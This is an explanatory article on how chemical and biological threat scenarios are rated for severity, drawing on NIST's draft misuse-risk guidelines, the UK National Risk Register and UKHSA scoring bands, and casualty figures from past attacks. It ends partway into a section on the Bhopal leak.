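# Rating the severity of chemical and biological threat scenarios

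## What severity means in a chemical or biological risk assessment

A severity rating estimates how much harm a chemical or biological threat scenario would do if someone carried it out. A threat scenario is a short description of the kind of actor, the kind of agent (the chemical, toxin or microbe that does the harm) and the people, animals or plants exposed to it. Health and emergency planners have long made these estimates, and companies that build large AI models now make them too, because nobody can prepare for everything and they need to decide what to look at first. The rating leaves out how likely the scenario is, whereas in ordinary speech a "serious risk" is usually both bad and fairly likely.

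*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) gives a useful public definition of severity in Appendix D. The AI Safety Institute at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the second public draft of these guidelines in January 2025. Dual-use foundation models are large general-purpose AI models, like those behind chatbots, that people could use for serious harm as well as for good. For chemical and biological misuse, NIST suggests that a developer first choose representative scenarios spanning different scales of harm. The developer then evaluates each scenario on its severity, its counterfactual effect (what access to the model adds to an actor's existing abilities) and the likelihood that models will help an actor past some barrier. NIST describes these factors in words and gives no scoring scale.

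The guidelines are voluntary and appear to be still a draft, so nobody has to apply their severity factor, and its value lies in how it defines severity. *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST's announcement of the second draft, set 15 March 2025 as the deadline for comments, and no final version seems to have followed. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a slide deck from March 2026, has entries for AI 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4 but not for the guidelines, AI 800-1. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a July 2026 paper on chemical and biological testing, still lists the second draft in its references. The institute that wrote the draft has since been renamed twice and is now NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), whose evaluations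 cover risks including biosecurity and chemical weapons.

### Harm on the assumption of success

NIST defines severity as the "magnitude and scope of potential harm if an actor successfully executes the threat scenario". An assessor rating severity therefore assumes the actor succeeds, then works out how many people fall ill, how many die and what else stops working. Because severity is conditional on success, it doesn't depend on whether the actor could succeed, and a scenario that nobody alive could carry out may still have a very high severity.

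Success here means that the actor completes the plan. The same completed plan could do more or less harm depending on who was nearby and how quickly doctors recognised the problem, so a severity estimate should be a range, even when an assessor later reduces it to a single grade.

Severity covers more than deaths. NIST's open-ended list of harms includes human illness and death; harm to the health of animals, plants and the environment; harm to US national security or economic security; and wider disruption of society. Each of these is an impact dimension, a kind of harm that an assessor can score. A scenario can score high on one dimension and low on another. For example, a crop disease may kill no one but deprive a farming region of income for years, and an assessor who counted only deaths would rank it lowest.

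The list comes from a US agency, and its security and economic items refer to the United States. Another government would name its own country instead. When an agent crosses borders, a rating limited to one country leaves out part of the harm.

Intent matters much less to severity than to likelihood. NIST mentions that organisations may also want to assess unintentional harm caused by researchers who lack safety expertise or oversight. In *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), its response to the NIST draft, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security urged the agency to give accidents more prominence. Severity ratings for deliberate and accidental harm can share most of their calculations, because the same people exposed to the same agent under the same conditions suffer the same harm whether or not anyone intended it.

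### What the companion factors measure

Severity depends on the scenario alone, while counterfactual effect also depends on the actor and the AI model. NIST points out that some actors already have a high chance of success by other routes, so access to a model adds little for them. This is more likely to be true of a state programme with expert staff and specialised facilities than of a lone person with neither. A catastrophic scenario can therefore have a counterfactual effect close to zero. Such a scenario should still worry a health ministry a great deal, even though it gives an AI developer little reason to change its product.

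The remaining factor, the likelihood that models will enable actors to overcome barriers, is only one part of the likelihood of an attack. NIST uses it to mean the chance that models will develop the relevant abilities within the period the assessment covers. It expects this chance to vary by barrier, since models may help more readily with technical knowledge than with physical necessities such as specialised equipment. The likelihood of an attack also depends on how many people want to carry one out, what resources they have and what controls stand in their way. Government agencies hold much of the information on actors, so NIST proposes that developers assess their models and agencies supply the context on threats.

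Sources disagree about whether AI can change the severity of an event or only its chance of success. NIST allows for both, and lists greater potential impact among the ways a model might add risk. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security goes further and describes specialised biological AI models, which analyse or generate biological sequences and structures, as crucial in raising the ceiling of harm. By contrast, *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (Walsh, 2024) recommends assuming, "until proven otherwise", that AI-assisted and conventional engineering have similar consequences when comparing them, because nobody had shown that AI-assisted engineering reaches outcomes that conventional engineering could not reach eventually. That argument rests on a lack of evidence in mid-2024, and AI has advanced a long way since, so it should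 not settle the question in 2026. In practice, an assessor can avoid much of the dispute by treating a more harmful version of an event as a new scenario with its own severity, instead of changing the severity of the original.

### Risk as scenario, probability and consequence

Severity is one part of risk. NIST's glossary defines risk as a combination of the probability and magnitude of a harm. Walsh uses a fuller form from the risk-analysis literature, the triplet (S, P, C), where S is a scenario, P is its probability and C is its consequence. An assessment lists one triplet for each scenario. Severity, as NIST uses the word, corresponds to C. Multiplying P by C gives the expected harm, which is the average harm over many imagined repetitions.

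Walsh works through a hypothetical case with a consequence of 100,000 deaths, a round number chosen for simplicity. Walsh based the probabilities on accuracy scores from an OpenAI experiment in which 50 people answered planning questions using only the internet and another 50 also had a chatbot. In 10,000 simulated runs that drew from those scores, the expected toll was 500 deaths without the chatbot and 1,700 with it, which implies probabilities of 0.5% and 1.7%. The last row of the table below is an invented example, added here to make a point about the first row.

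| Scenario | Deaths if it succeeds | Probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh's case, internet only | 100,000 | 0.5% | 500 |
| Walsh's case, internet and chatbot | 100,000 | 1.7% | 1,700 |
| A smaller, likelier event | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |

The first two rows have the same severity, so they should get the same severity rating. The increase of 1,200 expected deaths comes entirely from the higher probability. The first and last rows have the same expected toll of 500 deaths, but the events are very different. A health system might absorb the smaller one, but the larger would overwhelm it. A planner who saw only the figure of 500 could not tell the two events apart or know how many hospital beds to plan for.

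Walsh's figures are useful only as an illustration. The scores measure the accuracy of people's written answers, and planning something is very different from doing it. Walsh also reports that the OpenAI team found no statistical difference between the two groups in their ability to develop a plan.

Another reason to keep consequence and probability separate is that they rest on different evidence. Estimates of consequence draw on medicine, epidemiology and the record of past outbreaks and accidents. Estimates of probability draw on knowledge of hostile actors, and NIST lists the shortage of historical data on chemical and biological attacks among the main obstacles to estimating baseline risk. If an assessor multiplies the two at the start, a tenfold error in the guess about hostile actors makes the product wrong by the same factor, and readers who see only the product cannot trace the error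 to its source.

Walsh notes that the two terms depend on each other, because a more severe or unusual illness may provoke a stronger public-health response, which lowers the harm. Consequence also varies with the available vaccines and antibiotics, mask wearing, government decisions and even the weather. Severity therefore applies to an agent in a particular setting, with particular defences, and means little in the abstract. A country that improves its defences lowers the rating even if the microbe does not change.

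Some users of a risk assessment want a single figure that combines likelihood and severity. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes expected harm as the common measure for deciding when an AI model's potential for misuse has become too great. It calls for separate estimates of the harm that would occur without AI and the harm that AI adds. The proposal starts from representative scenarios for both cyberattacks and biology, but the paper concludes that the evidence for biology is too thin to support a quantitative floor. When assessors can't multiply likelihood by severity, a separate severity rating is often the best they can do.

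### Agents, spread and countermeasures

A chemical agent, such as chlorine gas, harms people by poisoning them. It does not multiply, so the toll depends on how many people it reaches and how much each of them takes in.

A toxin is a poison that a living organism makes, such as the one that causes botulism. Biosecurity writers, including Walsh, usually class toxins with biological threats because organisms make them. But the harm from a toxin grows as it does with a chemical, because a toxin cannot reproduce and a person poisoned by one has no infection to pass on.

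A pathogen is a microbe that causes disease and reproduces inside its host. Non-contagious pathogens rarely or never pass from one person to another. For example, the bacterium that causes tetanus enters through a wound, and the patient does not infect other people. A transmissible agent is a microbe that spreads from an infected host to another host, as the measles and influenza viruses do.

The key figure for a transmissible agent is the reproduction number, R, the average number of people infected by one infected person. An outbreak grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. If ten people are infected and R is 2, they infect twenty others, who infect forty, and the outbreak keeps growing until something lowers R. If R is 0.5, the ten infect five, who infect two or three, and the outbreak ends after about twenty cases, including the first ten. Immunity in the population, people's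 behaviour and public-health measures all change R.

The fatality rate is the share of people in a given group who die, so it depends on which group is counted. If 1,000 people are infected, 400 of them fall ill and 8 die, the disease kills 2% of those who fall ill and 0.8% of those infected. Total deaths can be calculated from either rate by multiplying it by the number of people in the matching group. An assessor who uses one rate in place of the other will be wrong by a factor of 2.5.

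A medical countermeasure is a vaccine, drug, antidote or diagnostic test that health workers use against an agent. Vaccines mostly act before exposure, antidotes act after it, and diagnostic tests help doctors decide whom to treat and whom to isolate. Cascading effects are harms that result from earlier harms and extend beyond the people, animals or plants first affected. They include further infections and harm to a heart patient who can't get a bed because the ward is full.

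### The two flags and the three scenario types

NIST says severity may matter especially for transmissible agents that could cause cascading effects beyond the initial release, and for agents with no reliable medical countermeasures. A chemical's direct casualties are limited to the people exposed to the release, whereas a transmissible agent can spread to others. A good treatment keeps many exposed people from dying, and without one the outcome depends on the body's own defences and on general care. Transmissibility and a lack of countermeasures are independent, so a scenario can involve both, either or neither.

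In its comments, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security agreed that transmissible agents deserve attention. It said some pathogens could pose extraordinary risks because people may have no natural immunity and countermeasures may be unavailable and slow to develop. NIST does not treat lack of immunity as a separate flag. It affects a severity estimate mostly by raising R, because an agent spreads faster where everyone is susceptible.

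NIST also sorts threat scenarios, as high-level examples, into three broad types:

- a known transmissible biological agent that could start an epidemic or pandemic;
- a known chemical or non-transmissible biological agent that affects a populated place;
- an enhanced or novel chemical or biological agent.

Chemicals and non-transmissible microbes belong to the same type, although lawyers, regulators and laboratories usually treat them separately. The grouping makes sense for rating severity because both mainly harm the health of people they reach directly. The category of enhanced or novel agents is not defined by transmissibility, so an agent in it may or may not spread. An assessor rating such an agent also has no past outbreak or accident involving the same agent to check the estimate against.

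## How harm is scored and combined into one rating

NIST names the kinds of harm that a severity rating should cover but leaves developers to invent their own scale. The UK government has published a scale and its assessors' scores in the National Risk Register, which covers emergencies that would hurt the whole country, such as floods, power failures, pandemics and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) materials. Each entry has separate scores for likelihood and "impact", which is roughly what NIST calls severity.

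The UK government keeps its full analysis classified, but it published the public version, the *National Risk Register 2026*, on 14 July 2026. Its companion booklet, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, gives the number of entries as 95 and briefly describes the method. The *National Risk Register 2025* describes the method more fully, and the two editions seem to share most of it.

### From a scenario to a score

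An assessor begins by choosing a scenario. Nobody can list every possible emergency, so the government picks a set that represents the wider range and plans for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or contaminated ground. One chemical accident can therefore represent several others that would place similar demands on hospitals.

The assessor then chooses how severe an event to assume, since an outbreak might end within weeks or last for years. The government uses a reasonable worst-case scenario as a basis for planning, not as a forecast. This is the worst plausible form of a risk after assessors have excluded highly unlikely variations.

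This choice can change the final score more than any later step. If an assessor discards a variation as too unlikely, the severity score leaves out the harm it would do, so a judgement about likelihood affects a score that is supposed to exclude likelihood. The published method gives no cut-off for how unlikely a variation must be before assessors discard it. The register can still include rare events, because its lowest likelihood band is for scenarios with less than a 0.2% chance of happening within the assessment period.

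A single worst-case scenario may also be the wrong one to plan for. Before 2023, the register's pandemic scenario assumed an illness like influenza. After COVID-19, the government said it would use several different scenarios. Where versions of a risk would differ a lot in impact or need different planning, the register lists them separately, as it does with coastal, river and surface-water flooding.

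The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), the government body for infectious disease and other health threats, explains in more detail how it builds a worst case. Its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) is the first edition of a health-only companion to the register. Analysts listed the forces that could shape each risk over five years, such as health technology and people's behaviour, and then assumed a bad but plausible course for each force. Readers who disagree with a scenario can at least look for the assumption they dispute.

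With the scenario fixed, assessors estimate its harm on seven impact dimensions:

- human welfare, which covers deaths, casualties and the need for evacuation or shelter;
- essential services such as healthcare, transport, food, water and energy;
- economic damage, including lost working hours;
- the environment;
- security, including the police, armed forces and borders;
- behaviour, including public outrage;
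- international order, including the country's foreign relations.

Each dimension is scored from 0 to 5 for the scope, scale and duration of the harm. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, some expert groups for the 2023 edition reviewed the risks within one theme, such as CBRN, while others compared one kind of impact across different risks. Comparing across risks matters because a 4 for disrupted services should represent the same level of harm after a flood as after an attack.

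The assessor turns an estimate into a score by finding the band it falls in. The table shows the example bands from the 2025 register beside those UKHSA published for its own assessment. A critical-care day is one day in intensive care for one patient.

| Score | Deaths (register) | Casualties (register) | Deaths (HSRA) | Critical-care days (HSRA) | Cost in £ (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | 1–18 | 0–40 | 0–99 | Millions |
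| 2 | 9–40 | 17–80 | 41–200 | 100–999 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 41–200 | 81–400 | 201–1,000 | 1,000–9,999 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | 1,001–5,000 | 10,000–99,999 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 | 5,001 or more | 100,000 or more | Tens of billions |

The register's casualty bands overlap slightly at two edges, which looks like a misprint. The 2026 edition appears to use the same bands. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a "moderate" impact in the new edition as up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds, which are the upper limits of score 3.

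Suppose an accident at a chemical plant kills 300 people, injures 1,500 and costs £4 billion. On the register's bands, it scores 4 for each of deaths, casualties and cost. The score for deaths is 4 for anything from 201 to 1,000 deaths, so an accident that killed 201 people would score the same as one that killed 1,000, but higher than one that killed 200.

The government describes the impact scale as logarithmic, which means that each extra point multiplies the harm. The upper limits for deaths are 8, 40, 200 and 1,000, each five times the one before, and the limits for cost rise tenfold from one band to the next. On a linear scale, a single pandemic would push every smaller event to the bottom of the chart.

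The scale also implies an exchange rate between deaths and money, which changes from score to score because the steps for the two differ. Score 2 starts at 9 deaths or £10 million, which is about £1.1 million per death. Score 5 starts just above 1,000 deaths or at £10 billion, which is about £10 million per death. These rates may be unintentional, but anyone who compares a 5 for deaths with a 5 for cost is using the £10 million figure.

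### Scores for a pandemic and for CBRN attacks

In the 2026 register, a pandemic has the highest impact score, 5 ("catastrophic"). The scenario is a "disease X", the World Health Organization's name for a possible future pandemic from a pathogen that nobody has identified. It assumes that up to half the population falls ill. The government puts the chance of this at 5% to 25% over five years.

The CBRN entries are harder to interpret because the 2026 guide identifies them only by number, as 7, 8 and 9. The 2025 register labels number 7 larger-scale, number 9 medium-scale and number 8 smaller-scale. The table uses these labels on the assumption that they still apply.

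| Entry | Impact score, 2025 | Impact score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 5 | 5 |
| Larger-scale CBRN attacks | 5 | 5 |
| Outbreak of an emerging infectious disease | 4 | 4 |
| Medium-scale CBRN attacks | 3 | 4 |
| Smaller-scale CBRN attacks | 2 | 2 |

The guide does not explain the rise for medium-scale attacks. It notes only that further evidence on impact and likelihood has strengthened some of the state and terrorist assessments.

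Each CBRN score is an average over several scenarios, because the government groups its most sensitive risks to avoid publishing details. The larger-scale group averages 5, the top of the scale, so nearly every scenario in it must score at or close to 5. An average of 3 is much less informative, because it could come from two scenarios that both score 3 or from one that scores 5 and one that scores 1.

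The grouping also combines agents that cause harm in very different ways. In the 2023 edition, the Cabinet Office's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks* covers chemical, biological and radiological or nuclear scenarios on one page, and its biological scenarios range from a small targeted incident to a widespread event with catastrophic impacts. A local planner can't tell from the group score whether the agent spreads between people or whether hospitals could treat it, though both affect what to prepare. The secrecy is reasonable, but it means the public CBRN scores are better for comparing broad sizes of attack than for planning a response to any one attack.

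### The same deaths on three scales

UKHSA uses the register's scenario wherever the two assessments cover the same risk, but the scores can differ because UKHSA's bands for deaths are one step higher. An event that kills 3,000 people scores 5 for deaths on the register's scale and 4 on UKHSA's. The higher bands add one more level for large events, which is useful because the agency deals almost entirely with these. They also make the scale less detailed for small events, so no deaths and 40 deaths both score 1.

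UKHSA did not change the cost bands, so an event now needs about five times as many deaths to score the same as a given financial loss. This is strange for an assessment that focuses on health. The agency at least partly makes up for it by also scoring other health effects, including illness and demand for hospital treatment.

UKHSA also declined to score disease X. It expects such a disease to resemble one of the scenarios it did score, such as pandemic influenza or a new coronavirus, and it did not think its method suited a wholly hypothetical threat. The national register instead assumes that a given share of the population falls ill. Both positions are defensible, because a planner needs some figure for a new pathogen, but that figure has to be assumed, whereas a score for influenza can draw on past pandemics.

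*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger scale. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and then revise their own. The 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, one of which covers cyberattacks and weapons, including chemical and biological weapons.

The severity scale runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and defines its levels across ten areas of harm. "Catastrophic" means, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. "Severe" covers up to a million deaths and losses from $100 million to $10 billion. "Substantial" means 1 to 99 casualties or losses from $1 million to $100 million. These limits leave losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level.

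On this scale, the imaginary event with 3,000 deaths is rated only "severe", as are events with 300 and 900,000 deaths. Such a wide band is workable for a global survey of AI risks, but a health ministry could not plan with it. A score therefore means little to a reader who doesn't know which scale it comes from.

The averages in the Delphi study also differ from severity as NIST defines it, because they include the experts' view of how likely each level of harm is. The experts spread their probabilities across the five levels for the period from late 2025 to late 2030. Two risks can therefore have the same average but different chances of the worst outcome. AI systems with dangerous capabilities and competition between AI developers both averaged 3.49, but the estimated chance of a catastrophe was 21.5% for the first and 16.6% for the second. The confidence intervals overlap, so this difference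 may not be real.

### Choosing a rule for combining scores

Once each dimension has a score, someone must choose a rule for combining the scores into one rating. The table shows the ratings that different rules give to two invented scenarios, each scored on five dimensions. Scenario A scores 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, which means it is catastrophic in one way and minor in every other. Scenario B scores 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, which means it does limited harm of every kind.

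| Rule | A | B | Which ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.8 | 2.0 | B |
| Maximum | 5 | 2 | A |
| Weighted sum, 20% on the first dimension | 1.8 | 2.0 | B |
| Weighted sum, 40% on the first dimension | 2.6 | 2.0 | A |
| Total harm, if each point is a factor of ten | 10,004 | 50 | A |
| Total harm, if each point is a factor of five | 629 | 25 | A |
| Unmerged profile | 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | No ranking |

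The total-harm rows convert each score back into an amount. If a score of 1 stands for one unit of harm and each additional point multiplies the harm by ten, a score of 2 stands for 10 units and a score of 5 for 10,000. On the first dimension alone, A is a thousand times worse than B. Across all five dimensions, A is about 200 times worse, because B does somewhat more harm on the other four. If each point multiplies the harm by five instead, A is still about 25 times worse overall.

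The mean ranks the scenarios the other way because it averages the labels rather than the harm. On a logarithmic scale, averaging the labels gives the same ranking as the geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five amounts multiplied together. This is about 6.3 units for A and 10 for B. In the geometric mean, four small amounts can offset most of an enormous one, although four minor harms do nothing to make up for a catastrophe. If the bands rose by equal amounts, the mean would be a sensible rule and B would be slightly worse, with 10 units of harm to A's 9.

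UKHSA nevertheless scores each measure from 1 to 5 and averages the results into an overall score. For many health emergencies this may matter little, because a large epidemic tends to score highly for deaths, hospital demand and economic loss together. The risk is greater for a narrow harm, such as an event that kills many people but leaves services and businesses working. If an assessor then rounds the average to a whole number, A and B both get a rating of 2.

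Averages also depend on how many things the assessor measures. If the assessor adds a sixth dimension and A scores 1 on it, A's mean drops from 1.8 to about 1.7, although the event is no less harmful. If every measure counts equally, a dimension split into six measures has three times the weight of one split into two.

The national register's impact score seems to be closer to the maximum of its seven dimension scores. The government describes it as "driven by the most severe consequences", but the guide gives no formula, and the 2025 edition mentions only that assessors combine the scores.

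A recent change offers indirect evidence about the rule for combining scores. The 2025 register put failure of the water supply in the lowest impact band. The 2026 register puts it in the highest, and the UK government attributes the increase to new analysis showing much larger effects on essential services. If the overall score were an equal average of seven dimensions, even a rise from 0 to 5 on essential services would raise it by only about 0.7. Unless the assessors also raised several other dimensions, they must have given the highest-scoring dimension far more influence than an equal average would.

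The maximum has faults too. It gives A the same rating as a scenario that scores 5 on everything. It also depends heavily on one judgement. If an expert cuts A's top score from 5 to 3, its maximum falls by two points, while its mean falls by 0.4.

The maximum can even rank scenarios in the wrong order when harm is spread across many dimensions. Suppose one scenario scores 4 on all seven dimensions and another scores 5 on one and 1 on the other six. If each score represents five times the harm of the score below it, as in the register's bands for deaths, the first scenario does 875 units of harm and the second does 631, but the maximum ranks the second as worse. If each score represents ten times the harm of the one below, the second scenario is worse and the maximum ranks them correctly.

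A weighted sum lets an assessor give some dimensions more weight than others. In the example, A scores 1 + 4w, where w is the weight on the first dimension and the weights add up to 1. B scores 2 whatever the weights are, so A ranks higher only when w is above 25%. If the first dimension is human deaths, most people would probably give it more than that. If it is damage to crops, many would give it less, and a disaster for farmers would then rank below a set of limited harms. The weights express values, so it helps if somebody publishes and defends them. Weighting doesn't fix the problem with averaging labels on a logarithmic scale. To fix that, the assessor has to add up estimated harms in a common unit, which means deciding how much a death, a closed hospital and a lost harvest are worth relative to each other.

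All these rules assume that a 5 in one column is about as bad as a 5 in another. Saeri and colleagues doubt this is true of their own scale. They suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime, one of their examples of catastrophe, might be comparable to more than 100 million deaths rather than more than one million. If so, two scenarios with the same maximum score could differ a hundredfold in severity, even before any scores are added.

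An assessor can avoid the problem by publishing the scores without merging them. Readers can then see that A causes severe harm of a narrow kind, while B causes mild harm of many kinds. But the assessor can rank one scenario as worse than another only if it is at least as bad on every dimension and worse on at least one. A scenario scoring 5, 2, 2, 2, 2 is worse than both A and B by that test, but A and B remain unranked, even though someone with a limited budget still has to choose between them.

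Both British assessments keep some information outside the combined score. For the register, departments collect written evidence on how each scenario would affect vulnerable people. UKHSA rates the extra burden on groups such as prisoners and people in social care as high, moderate or low, or records that it lacks the information.

The maximum is the best of the simple rules for deciding which chemical and biological scenarios to examine first. Its typical mistake is to send a lesser scenario for a second look, which is less serious than the mean's typical mistake of ranking a catastrophe too low. Assessors should report the profile alongside the rating so that readers can see which dimension produced it and separate scenarios that tie. A band is too coarse for dividing money among the scenarios that pass this first screening, so assessors need the estimates themselves for that decision.

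### What gets lost in the top band

The highest band has no upper limit, so 1,001 deaths and a million deaths both score 5 on the register's scale. If half of a country of 70 million people fell ill and 1% of the sick died (a rate invented for easy arithmetic), there would be 350,000 deaths, about 350 times the number needed for a 5.

If the bands for deaths continued upwards, with each threshold five times the last, score 6 would begin above 5,000 deaths, score 7 above 25,000 and score 8 above 125,000. The imaginary pandemic, which kills 350,000 people, would score 8. Because scores are capped at 5, it gets the same score as an event that kills 1,001 people. A measure that cut the pandemic's deaths by nine-tenths, to 35,000, would not change its score, so an official who judged policies by their effect on the rating would conclude that the measure had no benefit.

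The cap matters most for transmissible agents, whose toll can keep growing after the first exposures. It is also why a pandemic, a larger-scale CBRN attack and a failure of the water supply can all have the same impact score in 2026. All three pass the threshold for catastrophe, but the score doesn't show by how much. Raising the threshold, as UKHSA did for deaths, only means that the problem starts at a higher toll. Even on the Delphi scale, whose top band starts at a million deaths, two million deaths and two hundred million fall in the same band.

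The simplest remedy is to print the estimated range next to the band, for example "5 (100,000 to 600,000 deaths)". An assessor could instead extend the scale past 5. A score of 8 may look more exact than the evidence allows, but giving every very large disaster a 5 hides differences the assessor knows about.

### Duration, reversibility and geographic scope

One way to include duration is to measure harm in units that include time, such as critical-care days. If 1,000 patients each need ten days of intensive care, they use 10,000 critical-care days, which scores 4 on UKHSA's bands. If 5,000 patients each need two days, the total and the score are the same. Equal scores may be fair for staffing over a whole year, but the second case could be far worse for a hospital with a fixed number of beds, because the patients might all arrive in the same week. An assessor who cares about overload should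 score peak demand as well as the total.

This system is poorly suited to harm that lasts for years. The register covers acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response, and the government assesses chronic risks by a separate method. UKHSA also concentrates on the acute phase, though it recognises that emergencies can have long-term health effects. A chemical accident that injures people's lungs in an afternoon and shortens their lives over 20 years is partly an acute risk and partly a chronic one, so its later harm is easy to undercount.

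The register's three criteria of scope, scale and duration do not cover whether harm is reversible. Harm can last for years and still be reversible, as when a city may need five years to reopen a contaminated district, while the extinction of a species is permanent. An assessor who treats permanent harm as very long harm must choose a cut-off date, and that date can decide the score. If later losses are given the same weight as earlier ones, a loss of £200 million a year scores 4 for cost over five years (£1 billion) and 5 over 50 years (£10 billion). Noting beside the score that some of the harm is permanent avoids relying on an arbitrary date.

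A severity rating depends on whose losses the assessor counts. The register concentrates on harm within the UK, even when the event happens abroad, and UKHSA also assesses national risks. An epidemic that killed 900 people in Britain and 400,000 elsewhere would score 4 for deaths on the register's scale. The international dimension would include some of the damage to aid programmes and foreign relations, but not the 400,000 deaths themselves.

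The same problem appears at the local level. An accident that kills 30 people in one small town scores 2 nationally, though it may be the worst disaster in the town's history and far more than its hospital can handle. Partly for this reason, England's 38 local resilience forums, which bring together the emergency services, councils and health providers, publish their own risk registers. An assessor can likewise score the same scenario separately for the town, the country and the world. Smaller countries would also need their own bands, since 1,000 deaths is a hundred times larger as a share of a population of 700,000 than of 70 million.

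## Harm that ends with the people exposed

A chemical, a toxin or a non-contagious microbe harms only the people it reaches. An assessor can therefore estimate the number of deaths with one multiplication:

deaths = people exposed × chance of illness × fatality rate

The chance of illness is the share of exposed people who fall ill, and the fatality rate here is the share of ill people who die. If an agent reaches 1,000 people, 30% of them fall ill, and 10% of those who fall ill die, then the death toll is 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 30. Another 270 people fall ill and survive.

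Errors in the three inputs also multiply. If each input could be half or twice the assessor's estimate, the toll could be as low as 4 deaths (500 × 0.15 × 0.05) or as high as 240 (2,000 × 0.6 × 0.2). On the bands in the UK's National Risk Register, 4 deaths score 1 and 240 score 4. These extremes are unlikely because all three errors would have to be in the same direction.

The formula also treats everyone as if they had the same exposure, which is rarely true. Suppose that 250 of the 1,000 people are heavily exposed, and 150 of them fall ill and 27 die. The other 750 are lightly exposed, and 150 of them fall ill and 3 die. The totals are still 300 ill and 30 dead. Now suppose the agent lightly exposes another 750 people. The simple formula applies a 3% death rate to everyone exposed and predicts about 52 deaths, while calculating the two groups separately gives 33. The simple formula overstates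 deaths more as the number of lightly exposed people grows, so it is better to calculate each group separately where the data allow.

The inputs are harder to find when the agent is a microbe. A microbe multiplies inside the patient, so illness may begin days after exposure, and health officials may not know who was exposed until people start to fall ill. If the disease is not contagious, however, patients do not expose anyone else, and the same formula applies.

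### Why the toll has a ceiling

In the 30-death example, the illness itself could kill at most 1,000 people, the number exposed. Patients don't pass the illness on, so anyone else would have to be exposed to the agent to fall ill. Once the agent has gone, or everyone has moved out of its reach, no one else can be added to the group at risk, although some of those already in it may die much later.

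Evacuation reduces expected deaths in proportion to the number of people who leave in time. If 400 of the 1,000 people do so, and their average risk is the same as the whole group's, expected deaths fall from 30 to 18. Each exposure avoided protects one person, whereas with a transmissible agent it would also protect everyone that person might have infected.

People who come to help can also be exposed, which raises the maximum number of casualties. After the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, one hospital counted 110 affected medical staff as well as 639 patients, according to *Gaps in Prehospital Care for Patients Exposed to a Chemical Attack*, a review of studies on emergency treatment. *Epidemiological findings of major chemical attacks in the Syrian war* (Rodriguez-Llanes, Guha-Sapir and colleagues, 2018) reports that contamination sickened and killed medical staff and first responders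 who were treating victims of chemical attacks in Syria.

Whatever a patient passes to a nurse is part of the original amount of the substance, so less remains at each step and the chain soon ends. The spread can still look like contagion, since the Tokyo hospital had about one affected staff member for every six patients. An assessor can account for it by including rescuers and hospital staff in the number of people exposed.

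### Tokyo and Ghouta

On 20 March 1995, members of the Aum Shinrikyo sect attacked Tokyo subway trains with the nerve agent sarin. *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors* (Sugiyama, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2020) lists 13 deaths and 6,226 people who filed injury reports with the police. *Deliberate chemical attack* (Byers, 2014) lists 12 deaths, with 54 people severely injured, 980 moderately affected and more than 5,000 who sought care.

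The one-death difference hardly affects a rating, but the definition of a casualty can change it a lot. Tokyo scores 2 for deaths on the register's bands. For casualties it scores 2 if only the severely injured count, 4 if the moderately affected count too, and 5 if everyone who sought care counts. The widest definition is the most useful for planning emergency departments, because staff have to examine a person before they know the injury is mild.

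The attack on Ghouta, a group of Damascus suburbs, on 21 August 2013 was much deadlier. Investigators from the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons confirmed that the agent was sarin. Published death counts range from 355 to 1,466, partly because people were counting different things.

The lowest figure covers only three hospitals supported by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. According to MSF (2013), these hospitals received about 3,600 patients in less than three hours, and 355 of them reportedly died. This count leaves out anyone who died at home or in another hospital. Rodriguez-Llanes and colleagues counted 923 deaths, using a database whose field reporters document each victim individually, and described such figures as arguably a verifiable minimum.

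Other counts are higher. The Syrian Network for Human Rights counts 1,144 dead and about 5,935 injured, according to *Syrian rights group says survivors of 2013 Ghouta chemical attack still suffering* (Altawell, 2026). In 2013, the White House published a preliminary US government assessment of 1,429 deaths. The highest figure, 1,466, comes from a survivors' association and appears in *Ghouta chemical attack* (Hadawe, 2026), a report for Syria's state news agency.

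A cautious range for the whole attack is about 900 to 1,500 deaths. The hospital figure covers only part of the attack, so it should not be the lower end of the range. Even this narrower range crosses a boundary on the register's scale, where 923 deaths score 4 and 1,144 score 5.

The two attacks also show that a fatality rate from one attack can be badly wrong for another, even when the agent is the same. About 10% of the patients at the three Syrian hospitals died, compared with about 0.2% of the people known to have been hurt in Tokyo. The rates are not strictly comparable, because hospital patients and people who report an injury to the police are different groups, but the gap is nearly fiftyfold. One difference was that Ghouta was under a siege that limited medical supplies.

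### Bhopal and the height of the ceiling

On the night of 2 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and reached more than 500,000 people. The leak is this section's clearest example of how large a bounded harm can be.

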